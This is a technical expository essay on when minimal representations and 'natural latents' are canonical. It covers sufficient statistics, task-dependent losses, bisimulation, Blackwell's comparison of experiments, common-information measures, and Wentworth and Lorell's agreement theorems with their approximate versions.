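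A modified theorem holds if we keep the first axiom and otherwise require only that histories with the same representation give the same distribution over the next observation for every action. By the first axiom, two histories that share a representation still share one after each is extended by the same action and observation. They therefore give the same predictions for the next observation and every later one under any plan. This puts them in the same state of the ε-transducer, so the coarsest representation is the ε-transducer's state instead of the posterior.

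Chattopadhayay and Halder consider pairs of hidden states that give the same observations and are equally likely to follow any given state and action. They prove that after the first step the posterior always gives both states the same probability, so keeping these indistinguishable states separate adds nothing to the belief. The lamp doesn't meet this condition because pressing the switch when the lamp is off always turns it on.

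The agent's beliefs about the lamp come entirely from its prior and its own actions. If it starts out 70% sure that the lamp is off, it will always be either 70% or 30% sure of that. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes the general pattern for parameters. The data are informative only about the minimal sufficient parameter, which is the smallest summary of the parameters that determines the distribution of the data. Given that summary, the posterior for everything else equals the prior.

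The prior can still let an agent learn a quantity that the likelihood can't identify. Florens and Simoni show that in some models with infinitely many parameters, the prior makes such a quantity a function of quantities that the likelihood can identify, so a Bayesian with unlimited data learns it too. In models with finitely many parameters, this requires a degenerate prior, and they call the resulting identification "completely artificial".

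An agent that only predicts its observations does not need to remember whether the lamp is on. If its reward depends on the lamp, it has to keep track of the switch, even though no observation will ever show whether it has done so correctly.

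## Does the minimal representation depend on the task?

The conditional distribution of the future given the past is the smallest summary that predicts everything about the future. An agent with a single decision to make often needs much less information. Suppose a machine prints 1,000 flips of a fair coin and then prints the same sequence again. Predicting the second half takes 1,000 bits of memory, because each possible first half leads to a different prediction. An agent that only has to bet on whether the second half begins with heads needs one bit.

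### One distribution, three losses

A loss function sets the penalty for each answer, depending on the truth. A best answer for an input is one with the lowest expected penalty for that input. Sevetlidis calls a representation of the input Bayes-sufficient for a given distribution and loss if some function of the representation gives a best answer for almost every input.

If the best answer is always unique, it is the minimal Bayes-sufficient representation, because it is sufficient and every other sufficient representation determines it.

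Suppose a weather station's instrument has three readings, and the forecaster has to predict tomorrow's rain.

| Reading | P(0 cm) | P(1 cm) | P(3 cm) | Mean | Most likely amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 cm | 0 cm |

Under squared loss, the forecaster names an amount a and pays (a − Y)², where Y is the actual rainfall. If m is the mean of Y given the reading, the expected penalty is

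E[(a − Y)²] = (a − m)² + Var(Y)

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best answer is m. The forecaster can therefore merge A and B, even though A makes 1 cm certain and B rules it out.

Under log loss, the forecaster gives a probability q(y) for each amount and pays −log₂ q(y) for the amount y that occurs. If the true probabilities are π(y), the expected penalty exceeds its minimum by

Σ π(y) log₂(π(y)/q(y))

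The excess loss is positive unless q = π, so the forecaster has to report the whole conditional distribution and keep all three readings separate. If A and B are equally common, merging them adds one bit of loss per forecast on days when either occurs.

A third forecaster receives the same penalty for any answer other than the exact amount. Its best answer is the most likely amount, so it can merge B and C but not A and B. Neither two-class summary is a function of the other, so a forecaster with both tasks needs all three classes.

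The summary for log loss is sufficient for any other loss that depends only on the answer and the rainfall, because it preserves the conditional distribution of rainfall, which determines the expected loss of every answer. Likewise, when Y is the entire future, causal states are sufficient for any loss that depends only on the answer and that future.

When answers tie for best, the minimal representation may not be unique. Suppose the only best answer is a for one input and b for another, while a and b are equally good for a third. The third input can be merged with either of the others. Each merge gives a sufficient summary that cannot be reduced further, but the two summaries contain different information.

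Sevetlidis tested how much unnecessary information networks keep. His synthetic data has ten kinds of input, each with a different probability of a "yes" label, from 5% to 95%. Choosing the likelier label requires sorting the inputs into only two classes, but minimizing log loss requires distinguishing all ten kinds. He trained networks on noisy versions of the inputs, then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to identify the kind of input from each network's internal representation. If a representation contained only the likelier label, a probe would reach 20% accuracy.

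The probe reached 21% on a narrow network trained to choose the label and 37% on a wide one. On networks trained to give probabilities, it reached 48% and 58%. The wide network trained to choose the label had kept information that its task didn't require. The scores for the probability networks are harder to interpret, because a probe can miss information that is present.

### When actions have consequences

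An agent that acts repeatedly has to know what each action leads to, so it can't merge two states just because they have the same best action now. Bisimulation groups states so that, for every action, two states in the same class give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class.

For example, a delivery robot might pass a screen showing random pictures. Predicting the robot's camera images requires a model of the screen. If the pictures affect neither the robot's movements nor its rewards, bisimulation can merge states that differ only in what is on the screen. If the reward depends on the lamp in the sealed room, bisimulation must distinguish states that differ in the lamp, even though predicting observations doesn't require it.

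Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, extend the idea to agents that plan with skills, such as "walk to the next corner", instead of single movements. They allow two histories to share a class only if the same skills are available after both and each skill has:

- the same expected total reward while it runs
- the same probability of ending in each class, discounted for the time the skill takes.

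For a fixed set of skills, there is a unique coarsest valid grouping of histories. It puts two histories in the same class if a chain of histories connects them, with each neighbouring pair merged by some valid grouping. Planning with these classes is provably as good as planning with full histories, provided that the agent uses only the skills in the set. A different set of skills might allow a better plan and require different classes.

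If each new skill is a fixed number of old skills performed in sequence, every valid grouping of states remains valid, so the coarsest valid grouping either stays the same or becomes coarser. For example, suppose two states always lead to the same place in two steps, but one gives the agent a coin on the first step and the other on the second. Without discounting, an agent that plans one step at a time has to distinguish the two states, while one that plans two steps at a time can merge them.

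Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They limited the information in the planner's state and compared skills of different lengths. As they tightened the limit, planning success fell first for the shortest skills and last for the longest. A probe explained 98% of the variance in the robot's position from a state carrying about 56 bits with 20-step skills, but only 90% from a state carrying 121 bits with five-step skills. The longer skills handled more of the leg movements, so the planner's state held less about joint angles and velocities. These results agree with the theorem but don't test it directly, because the researchers trained each model separately and didn't require the long skills to be sequences of short ones.

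In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the world as a set of separate factors linked by cause and effect. For each task, they keep the factors that directly affect the reward and the factors from one step earlier that directly affect those. These factors can be too few for long-term planning. If a robot's battery affects its speed, its speed affects its position, and only its position affects the reward, their definition includes position and speed but leaves out the battery. A bisimulation would have to include the battery because its charge affects the robot's future speed.

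Their method learns a mask that selects parts of an existing world model's state, and they describe it as a practical surrogate for the formal definition. In a simulated block-stacking task, the selected parts closely matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper. They did not capture whether the gripper was open, which a robot ordinarily needs to know to pick up a cube. In simulation, the representation helped on new tasks, and removing the mask hurt performance more than removing the other parts of the learning objective. This is evidence that compact representations are useful, but not that the method finds the minimal sufficient one.

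### Information that is better for every goal

A representation can also be judged by how useful it is to every possible decision-maker. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared sources of information this way, where each source gives signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. One source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when someone who sees only the first source's signal can generate the second's by a fixed random rule.

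A person with the better source can generate the other signal and then act on it, which proves one direction. For the converse, we can describe each way of acting on a source by the probability of every action in every state. With finitely many states and signals, the ways of acting on the first source form a closed, bounded convex set. If the first source can't reproduce the second, some way of acting on the second source lies outside this set. A plane then separates that way of acting from the set, and the plane's coefficients define a utility function for which the second source is better.

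Blackwell proved the converse for two hypotheses in 1951 and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein proved it for finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

Many pairs of sources are incomparable. The following medical tests are based on an example in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017). Half the patients are sick.

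- Test 1 is positive for 90% of sick patients and never for healthy ones.
- Test 2 clears 90% of healthy patients and never clears a sick one.

Neither test is a noisy version of the other. Test 2 never clears sick patients, but sick patients can get either result on Test 1. A rule that uses Test 1's result to reproduce Test 2 could therefore never clear anyone, yet Test 2 does clear some healthy patients. The same argument, with the roles swapped, shows that Test 1 can't be reproduced from Test 2's result.

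Suppose treating a sick patient is worth 2, leaving a healthy one untreated is worth 1, and mistakes are worth 0. Test 1 has an expected value of 1.4 and Test 2 has one of 1.45, so a doctor should choose Test 2. If the values 2 and 1 are swapped, Test 1 is better. Both tests carry about 0.76 bits of information about whether the patient is sick, so the amount of information doesn't determine which test is better.

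A source with more information can be worse for a particular goal. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, one source carries about 0.66 bits about a three-valued state and the other carries 0.31, but the expected payoff is 3/8 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Much of the first source's information concerns a state in which the action makes no difference, so some decision-makers should choose the second source even though the first carries at least as much information under every prior.

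The number of available actions matters too. In *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show that when the world has three possible states, one source can be at least as good as another for every choice between two actions but worse for some choice among three. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes a less demanding, prior-free comparison that ranks more pairs of sources than Blackwell's.

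There is a smallest source that can replace both medical tests. It gives a positive result for 90% of sick patients, clears 90% of healthy patients, and is inconclusive for the rest. Counting inconclusive results as negative reproduces Test 1, and counting them as "not cleared" reproduces Test 2. Bertschinger and Rauh show that a smallest replacement always exists when the world has two possible states but may not when it has more. So even if we fix which sources an agent must be able to replace, there may be no canonical minimal noisy representation that can replace them.

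### When different goals select the same information

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent with limited memory. The agent sees one of finitely many situations, stores one of k signals, and then chooses an action using only that signal. The essay is about when different utility functions favour the same way of assigning signals to situations.

If the utility functions are unrestricted, the best representation depends heavily on the task. For any division of the situations into k classes, we can assign each class its own action and reward the agent only for choosing the action assigned to the situation's class. That division is then the only optimal one with k classes.

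The best division can also change completely with the size of the memory. Suppose the situations are the 12 cells of a grid with three rows and four columns, all equally likely. The agent earns 4 for correctly naming the row or 5 for correctly naming the column, but can name only one. If its memory can hold one of three signals, it should store the row, which earns 4 every time. Storing the column would earn only 3.75 on average, because the agent would name the correct column only three times in four. With four signals, it should store the column, which earns 5 every time and carries no information about the row.

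More agreement is possible if the utility functions depend on the situation only through some system, such as tomorrow's weather. The essay proves a version of Blackwell's theorem for this case: one way of assigning signals is at least as good as another for every such utility function exactly when the second signal, as a source of information about the system, is a noisy version of the first. Merging the situations that give the same distribution over the system is therefore best for all these goals, and no smaller set of signals is as good for all of them. The merged signal is again the conditional distribution. An agent without enough memory for it has to choose what to discard, and that choice still depends on its goal.

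Agents with different goals can share the same best representation even with a smaller memory, if different actions lead to the same outcomes and the agents care only about outcomes. In one of the essay's examples, a situation has a row from 1 to 4 and a column from 1 to 10. An agent that knows the row can get any of ten outcomes with 99% probability. It can get outcome r with certainty if it also knows that the column is r. With four signals, every agent that wants one of these outcomes should store the row. With a fifth signal, each agent should single out a situation in the column that matches the outcome it wants, so agents that want different outcomes should no longer store the same thing.

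The essay also proves results about averages over many utility functions, but acknowledges that these results establish only a weak form of convergence. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* likewise proposes that different systems will form similar abstractions under similar pressures, but notes that changes in architecture or training could break the similarity.

So a minimal representation is canonical only relative to a stated problem. The problem has to specify what the agent must predict or decide, how its answers are scored, which actions or skills it has, and, if its memory is too small for a sufficient summary, how much it can remember. If the representation must preserve the whole conditional distribution, it no longer depends on the loss, but someone still has to choose which variables the distribution covers. A machine's minimal representation for its own reward can therefore leave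 out distinctions that matter to people.

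## When must two agents' latent variables agree?

The minimal representations so far have been functions of the data, but agents can choose their latents more freely, as in the coin and urn models. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions under which one agent's latent must still be a function of the other's.

### Mediators and redunds

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a world model that covers two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant regions of a gas. Both models give the same joint distribution P(X₁, X₂), but Alice's uses a latent Λ_A and Bob's uses Λ_B. The models may describe the rest of the world differently.

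A latent Λ is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two microphones recording one speaker, each with its own independent background noise. The recordings are correlated, but the voice is a mediator because someone who already knew its exact sound would learn nothing about one recording from the other.

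A latent Λ′ is a redund if each observable alone determines it, which means that for some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

Karakasis and Saad give the example of two camera systems at a road junction that use different labels. When one system reports a "car", the other reports a "sedan" or an "SUV". Either system's label is enough to identify the object as a light vehicle.

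Each observable has to determine a redund every time, so it isn't enough that two observers sometimes know the same fact. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) gives an example in which the world is in one of four states. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 4, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 2. In state 2, both know that the state is 1 or 2. But in state 1 Alice doesn't know this, because she can't rule out state 4. The only non-trivial question that both can always answer is whether the state is 3.

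Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it is both a mediator and a redund. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can estimate it very accurately from either of two distant regions, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other. The temperature meets both conditions only approximately, but the theory is easiest to follow when they hold exactly.

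### Every mediator determines every redund

Wentworth and Lorell prove their main theorem with diagrams. In the exact case, a short calculation is enough.

Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund. Choose a value λ of Λ and a value a of Λ′, and let p be the probability that Λ′ = a given Λ = λ. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, each of them equals a with probability p, and the probability that both do is also p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so the probability that both equal a is p × p. Therefore p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ, up to null sets. (If Λ′ is continuous, the same argument works with events in place of single values.)

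Suppose Λ is natural. Every mediator determines Λ, because Λ is a redund, so Λ is the smallest mediator. Λ also determines every redund, because it is a mediator, so it is the largest redund. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to relabelling and null sets.

So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The two latents belong to different models, but we can compare them because Alice's equals f₁(X₁), which Bob's model also contains.

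In the coin and urn example, let X₁ be the odd-numbered flips in an infinite sequence and X₂ the even-numbered ones. The coin's bias is a natural latent because it equals the long-run fraction of heads in either half, and the halves are independent given the bias. Any latent that makes the two halves independent must therefore determine the long-run fraction of heads, including one chosen by the agent who believes in the urn.

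### Only natural latents give this guarantee

Suppose Alice wants a mediator that is a function of whatever mediator Bob chooses. Wentworth and Lorell show that her mediator must be a natural latent.

The proof uses the fact that each observable is a mediator. Once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, and then Alice's latent would have to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Alice's latent is therefore a redund, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

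A smallest mediator therefore exists exactly when a natural latent does. The golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, has neither. Its last symbol and its next symbol each mediate between its past, X₁, and its future, X₂. These symbols are the hidden states of the two minimal generative models described earlier. A smallest mediator would have to be a function of each. But the pairs 11, 10 and 01 can all occur, so any function of the last symbol that always agrees with a function of the next symbol must be constant. A constant is not a mediator here, because the past and the future are dependent.

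The converse requires exactly two observables. With three, conditioning on X₁ may not make X₂ and X₃ independent, so Bob can't always use X₁ as his latent. A simplified version of an example in Karakasis and Saad's tutorial shows how the converse can fail. Let U, V and T be independent coin flips, and let the observables be (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U). Each flip appears in two observables, so any latent that makes all three observables independent must determine all three flips. The triple (U, V, T) is therefore the smallest mediator, and Alice can be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent. But no single observable determines the triple, so it isn't natural.

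### Block tables and noisy bits

According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent over two observables X₁ and X₂ exists if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) always holds, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given this common value. If the observables take finitely many values, we can check this condition in their joint probability table.

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
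|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = a | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = b | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = c | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| X₁ = d | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The table has an upper-left block with total probability 0.6 and a lower-right block with total probability 0.4. Either observable reveals the block. Within a block, the rows are proportional, so once we know the block, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The block label is therefore a natural latent.

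We would expect this pattern if X₁ is the state of a system now and X₂ is its state much later. The block is whatever the system conserves, and the system loses the rest. Wentworth and Lorell give an approximate version, in which a random process almost certainly conserves one component of its state over some period and scrambles the other.

Separate blocks do not guarantee a natural latent. Suppose we change the four probabilities in the lower-right block to 0.15 and 0.05 for c, and 0.05 and 0.15 for d. Each observable still reveals the block, but within the lower block, 3 is now three times as likely as 4 given c, and 4 is three times as likely as 3 given d. The block label is still the largest redund, but it is no longer a mediator, so there is no natural latent.

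We can find the largest redund in any such table by linking each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it. A redund must be the same for linked values, so it is constant on each connected group, and the largest redund is the group's label. A largest redund therefore always exists, even when there is no smallest mediator. It corresponds to the intersection of the σ-algebras of X₁ and X₂, with the null sets included. According to Banerjee and Griffith, this idea appeared independently in work by Shannon, by Gács and Körner, by Hexner and Ho, and by Aumann, who used it to define common knowledge.

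A little noise can reduce the largest redund to a constant. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four pairs of values are possible, so they form one connected group and every redund is constant. The bits are dependent, so a constant is not a mediator, and no natural latent exists. The same is true if the copy is wrong one time in a million.

Even when a natural latent exists, the information left over in each observable need not have a canonical form. In the first table, an agent who knows the block label needs one more bit to recover X₁. That bit could separate a and c from b and d, or a and d from b and c. Either bit works, but neither is a function of the other. Banerjee and Griffith describe a similar example for what they call private information, and credit the general point to Hexner and Ho.

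### Two measures of common information

Information theorists had proposed two measures of what a pair of variables shares long before anyone spoke of natural latents. Gács and Körner's common information (1973), K, is the entropy of the largest redund. Wyner's (1975), C, is the least information that a mediator can carry about the pair:

C = min I(X₁, X₂; Λ), taken over all mediators Λ

Ordinary mutual information, I(X₁; X₂), lies between them. For a redund Λ′, the mutual information splits into two parts:

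I(X₁; X₂) = H(Λ′) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′)

The second part can't be negative, so K is at most I(X₁; X₂). The two are equal exactly when the largest redund leaves no dependence unexplained, which makes it a mediator and therefore natural. A mediator has to carry at least as much information about X₁ as X₂ does, so C is at least I(X₁; X₂). Karakasis and Saad show that the three quantities are equal for block tables like the first one, and otherwise both inequalities are strict. The LessWrong essay *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* concludes that an exact natural latent exists if and only if all three are equal.

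| Observables | K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block table | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Table with the altered lower block | 0.971 | 1.046 | 1.215 |
| Fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

For the noisy copy, the mediator that achieves Wyner's minimum is a third fair bit, W. X₁ and X₂ are both noisy copies of W, each wrong about 5.3% of the time. W carries 0.873 bits about the pair, while X₁ used as its own mediator carries one bit. But W is not a function of X₁, or even of X₁ and X₂ together, because both copies could be wrong. So the mediator that carries the fewest bits can fail to be the smallest in the sense that Alice needs.

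Continuous measurements usually behave like the noisy bit. If X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal and their correlation lies strictly between 0 and 1, every redund is constant, even though the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Such observables can have only approximate natural latents. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error for these latents.

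### Natural latents are minimal sufficient statistics

The earlier result about predicting the future from the past applies to any two observables X₁ and X₂ in standard Borel spaces. The conditional distribution of X₂ given X₁, written T₁, is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (Xu and Zheng, 2025) defines this concept for pairs of variables. Let T₂ be the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ for X₁.

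If a natural latent Λ exists, T₁ and T₂ both equal Λ up to relabelling. T₁ is sufficient, so it is a mediator, and by the main theorem it determines Λ. Λ is a function of X₁, and the observables are independent given Λ, so Λ is a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂. Since T₁ is minimal, Λ determines T₁. The same argument works for T₂ with the observables swapped.

Conversely, if T₁ and T₂ determine each other, then T₁ is a function of each observable alone. Since T₁ is also a mediator, it is a natural latent. We can therefore test for a natural latent by computing T₁ and T₂ and checking whether each determines the other.

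In the first block table, T₁ merges a with b and c with d, while T₂ merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The classes match, and both statistics give the block label. In the altered table, T₁ has to keep c and d separate, and T₂ has to do the same with 3 and 4. Each statistic has three classes, but c can occur with either 3 or 4, so the statistics don't determine each other. For the noisy bit, T₁ is X₁ and T₂ is X₂, which disagree 10% of the time.

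When there is no natural latent, an agent who predicts X₂ from X₁ still has a canonical minimal representation, and so does an agent who infers X₁ from X₂, but no single variable can serve as both representations.

A result from Xu and Zheng gives another way to run the test when the observables take finitely many values. They break the dependence between X₁ and X₂ into pairs of features. Each pair consists of a function of X₁ and a function of X₂ that are positively correlated, and features from different pairs are uncorrelated. Together, the features of X₁ form a minimal sufficient statistic for X₂. The features in pairs with a correlation of exactly 1 determine the largest redund, so a natural latent exists if and only if every pair has correlation 1. The first block table passes because its only pair has correlation 1. The altered table fails because it has a second pair with correlation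 0.5, and the noisy bit fails because its only pair has correlation 0.8.

### Two batches of 1,000 flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails were in the majority. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The observables are the two batches of flips.

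The bias is an exact mediator, and the median of the first batch, which is the majority outcome, is nearly a redund. The first batch determines this median exactly, and someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias only to within about 0.03, so for about 6% of coins, someone who sees only the second batch is seriously unsure which outcome was the majority in the first.

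The approximate form of the theorem implies that the bias must determine the median to within twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that this bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. One proof uses the fact that the batches are related only through the bias. The second batch therefore can't contain more information than the bias does about the median of the first, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median.

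In the example, the bias is a mediator and the median is an approximate redund, but neither is an exact natural latent. The median is a poor mediator because, even when we know that heads were in the majority, the number of heads in one batch is still strong evidence about the number in the other. The bias is not an exact redund because no finite batch determines it. A looser, stochastic definition of redundancy suits latents like the bias better, but Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw a proof that the two definitions give the same results when the conditions hold only approximately.

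### What the guarantee assumes

The agents must make the same predictions, but only about X₁ and X₂. This is reasonable for two agents who have learned from the same plentiful data, but less so when one is much better at prediction. If a machine forecasts X₂ from X₁ more accurately than its user does, the two have different joint distributions and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even a tiny difference matters in the exact case. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit, and Alice thinks X₂ is a perfect copy of it, while Bob thinks the copy is wrong once in a million times. The bit is a natural latent in Alice's model, but Bob's model has none. They might need millions of observations to find out who is right.

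The agents also have to divide the data into observables in the same way, because natural latents depend heavily on the division. Suppose a record consists of four bits. The first two are always equal, the last two are always equal, and the two pairs are independent. If X₁ is the first and third bits and X₂ is the second and fourth, the natural latent consists of two bits, one from each pair. If X₁ is instead the first two bits and X₂ is the last two, the observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant. So two agents can assign the same probability to every possible record and still have different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture observables that are separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't determine which division to use.

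The strongest assumption is that Bob's latent explains all the dependence between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell say that people typically aim for this when they build a generative model, but a model can predict just as well without it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same car from two sides, and the natural latent is the car's make and colour. Bob's model might have the make as its only latent and copy the colour directly from the first photograph to the second. He makes the same predictions as Alice, but his latent doesn't determine the colour.

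The theorem still holds if we count everything that carries information from X₁ to X₂ as part of Bob's latent. How much we learn from it depends on how Bob makes his predictions. If he looks back at the first photograph while predicting the second, his latent includes the whole photograph, which unsurprisingly determines the colour. If he has to put the first photograph away and predict from memory, we learn much more, because his predictions will be worse than Alice's unless his memory determines both the make and the colour.

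Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some function maps Bob's latents, taken together, to Alice's. None of his individual variables has to match hers, and the function may be hard to find or compute. For example, Bob's memory could store the colour in encrypted form along with the key and still satisfy the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

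## Do the agreement results survive approximation?

Unless the observables are independent, an exact natural latent requires some probabilities to be exactly zero. Take a table with two equally likely blocks, each made up of four cells with probability 1/8. The block label is a natural latent, and the exact common information K, which is the entropy of the largest redund, is one bit. Now give every cell outside the blocks a small probability ε, and take the same amount from every cell inside them. For ε = 0.001, the result is:

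| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = a | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| X₁ = b | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| X₁ = c | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| X₁ = d | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

Any value of X₁ can now occur with any value of X₂, so every redund is constant and K drops from one bit to zero. Wyner's common information, the least information a mediator can carry, only falls from 1 to 0.992 bits. K would still drop to zero if ε were 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Wyner's measure is uniformly continuous in the probabilities, while K is discontinuous. According to *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* (2022), K is zero except on a set of distributions of measure zero. An agent that gives every combination of values a nonzero probability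 will therefore always find that K is zero.

Longer records don't help. Gács and Körner considered two observers who see long runs of independent draws and try to compute the same random string, with a chance of disagreement that shrinks to zero. Their theorem, which *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) reproves, implies that the number of bits per draw they can agree on also shrinks to zero unless the table has separate blocks. In 1,000 draws from the table above, their two lists of block labels would differ in about eight places.

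The block label does survive if we tolerate a small fixed error. Let Λ be the label of the block that X₁ belongs to. X₁ determines Λ exactly, and Λ is an exact mediator because rows a and b are identical, as are rows c and d. The only error is that X₂ points to the wrong block 0.8% of the time, which leaves someone who sees only X₂ with 0.067 bits of uncertainty about Λ. This is small compared with the 0.933 bits of information that the observables share. The uncertainty shrinks smoothly with ε, to about 0.00015 bits when ε is one in a million.

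### Two kinds of approximate natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of each condition in bits. Both of their definitions use the same mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), which is the information the observables still share once Λ is known. They differ in the two redundancy errors:

- For a deterministic natural latent, the errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable.
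- For a stochastic natural latent, they are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), the amount that the second observable would add to what the first reveals about Λ.

The stochastic errors are never larger than the deterministic ones, because an observable can't remove more uncertainty than there is. They are much smaller for some latents for the table above. The hidden bit W in this comparison is fair, and each observable's block label copies it independently with an error rate of about 0.4%.

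| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error, stochastic | Total redundancy error, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block label of X₁ | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Hidden bit W | 0 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| W and ten unrelated coin flips | 0 | 0.059 | 20.076 |
| Constant | 0.933 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows why stochastic natural latents are not unique. Neither observable carries information about the ten flips, so including them in the latent adds no error under the stochastic definition. Alice's latent could include ten flips and Bob's ten different ones, and then neither latent would determine the other. Because an earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used the stochastic definition, it could guarantee only that Bob's latent contains everything that Alice's reveals about the observables.

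The deterministic definition rules out this noise. Suppose Λ has mediation error m, and Λ′ has deterministic redundancy errors r₁ and r₂. We can split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most r₁. The other term can only grow if we add X₂ to Λ′, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ m + r₂

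Together, these give H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂. If Λ and Λ′ are both deterministic natural latents with small errors, each almost determines the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives approximate minimality, maximality and uniqueness from this one inequality. In the example, the block labels of X₁ and X₂ are two different natural latents. The bound on the conditional entropy of one label given the other is 0.067 bits, which is also the exact value.

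The deterministic definition excludes many latents that people use. For a coin of unknown bias, H(Λ | X₁) is infinite because no finite batch of flips determines every digit of the bias. The stochastic errors, by contrast, are modest. In the earlier example with two batches of 1,000 flips, the second batch adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias. The two redundancy errors therefore total about one bit, while the batches share about 3.9 bits.

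Rounding the bias would make the deterministic errors finite. The last digits are mostly noise, so keeping them increases the redundancy errors. But discarding too many digits leaves the batches dependent given the rounded value, which increases the mediation error.

### A proof, a flaw and a new proof

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something like rounding can always turn a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one with comparable errors. This is true in the exact case, where the block label is a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case, and suggested that the errors should grow by a factor of no more than two or three.

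They claimed the bounty themselves in August 2025 with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, whose argument gave a factor of 9. The first main step was to replace Λ with a random draw from its distribution given one of the observables alone. The new latent meets one redundancy condition exactly, since the other observable can't add any information about it. The second was to find a latent whose errors could not all be reduced at once. According to the argument, any two values of such a latent compatible with the same observation give the same predictions, so one can merge them. Once all such values are merged, each observation is compatible with only one value, which makes the latent deterministic.

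Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but worked through the published proof instead. After about 20 hours, they found that its first step was wrong. That step was supposed to increase the errors by at most a bounded factor, but with Lorell's help they found cases where the factor is unbounded. The theorems about deterministic natural latents did not depend on this step, but there was no longer any reason to think they also covered stochastic ones.

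Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), then looked for a counterexample to the conjecture itself and did not find one. They numerically compared the sum of the three errors for the best stochastic and best deterministic latents. When both observables were bits, the deterministic total was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic one. For observables with three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

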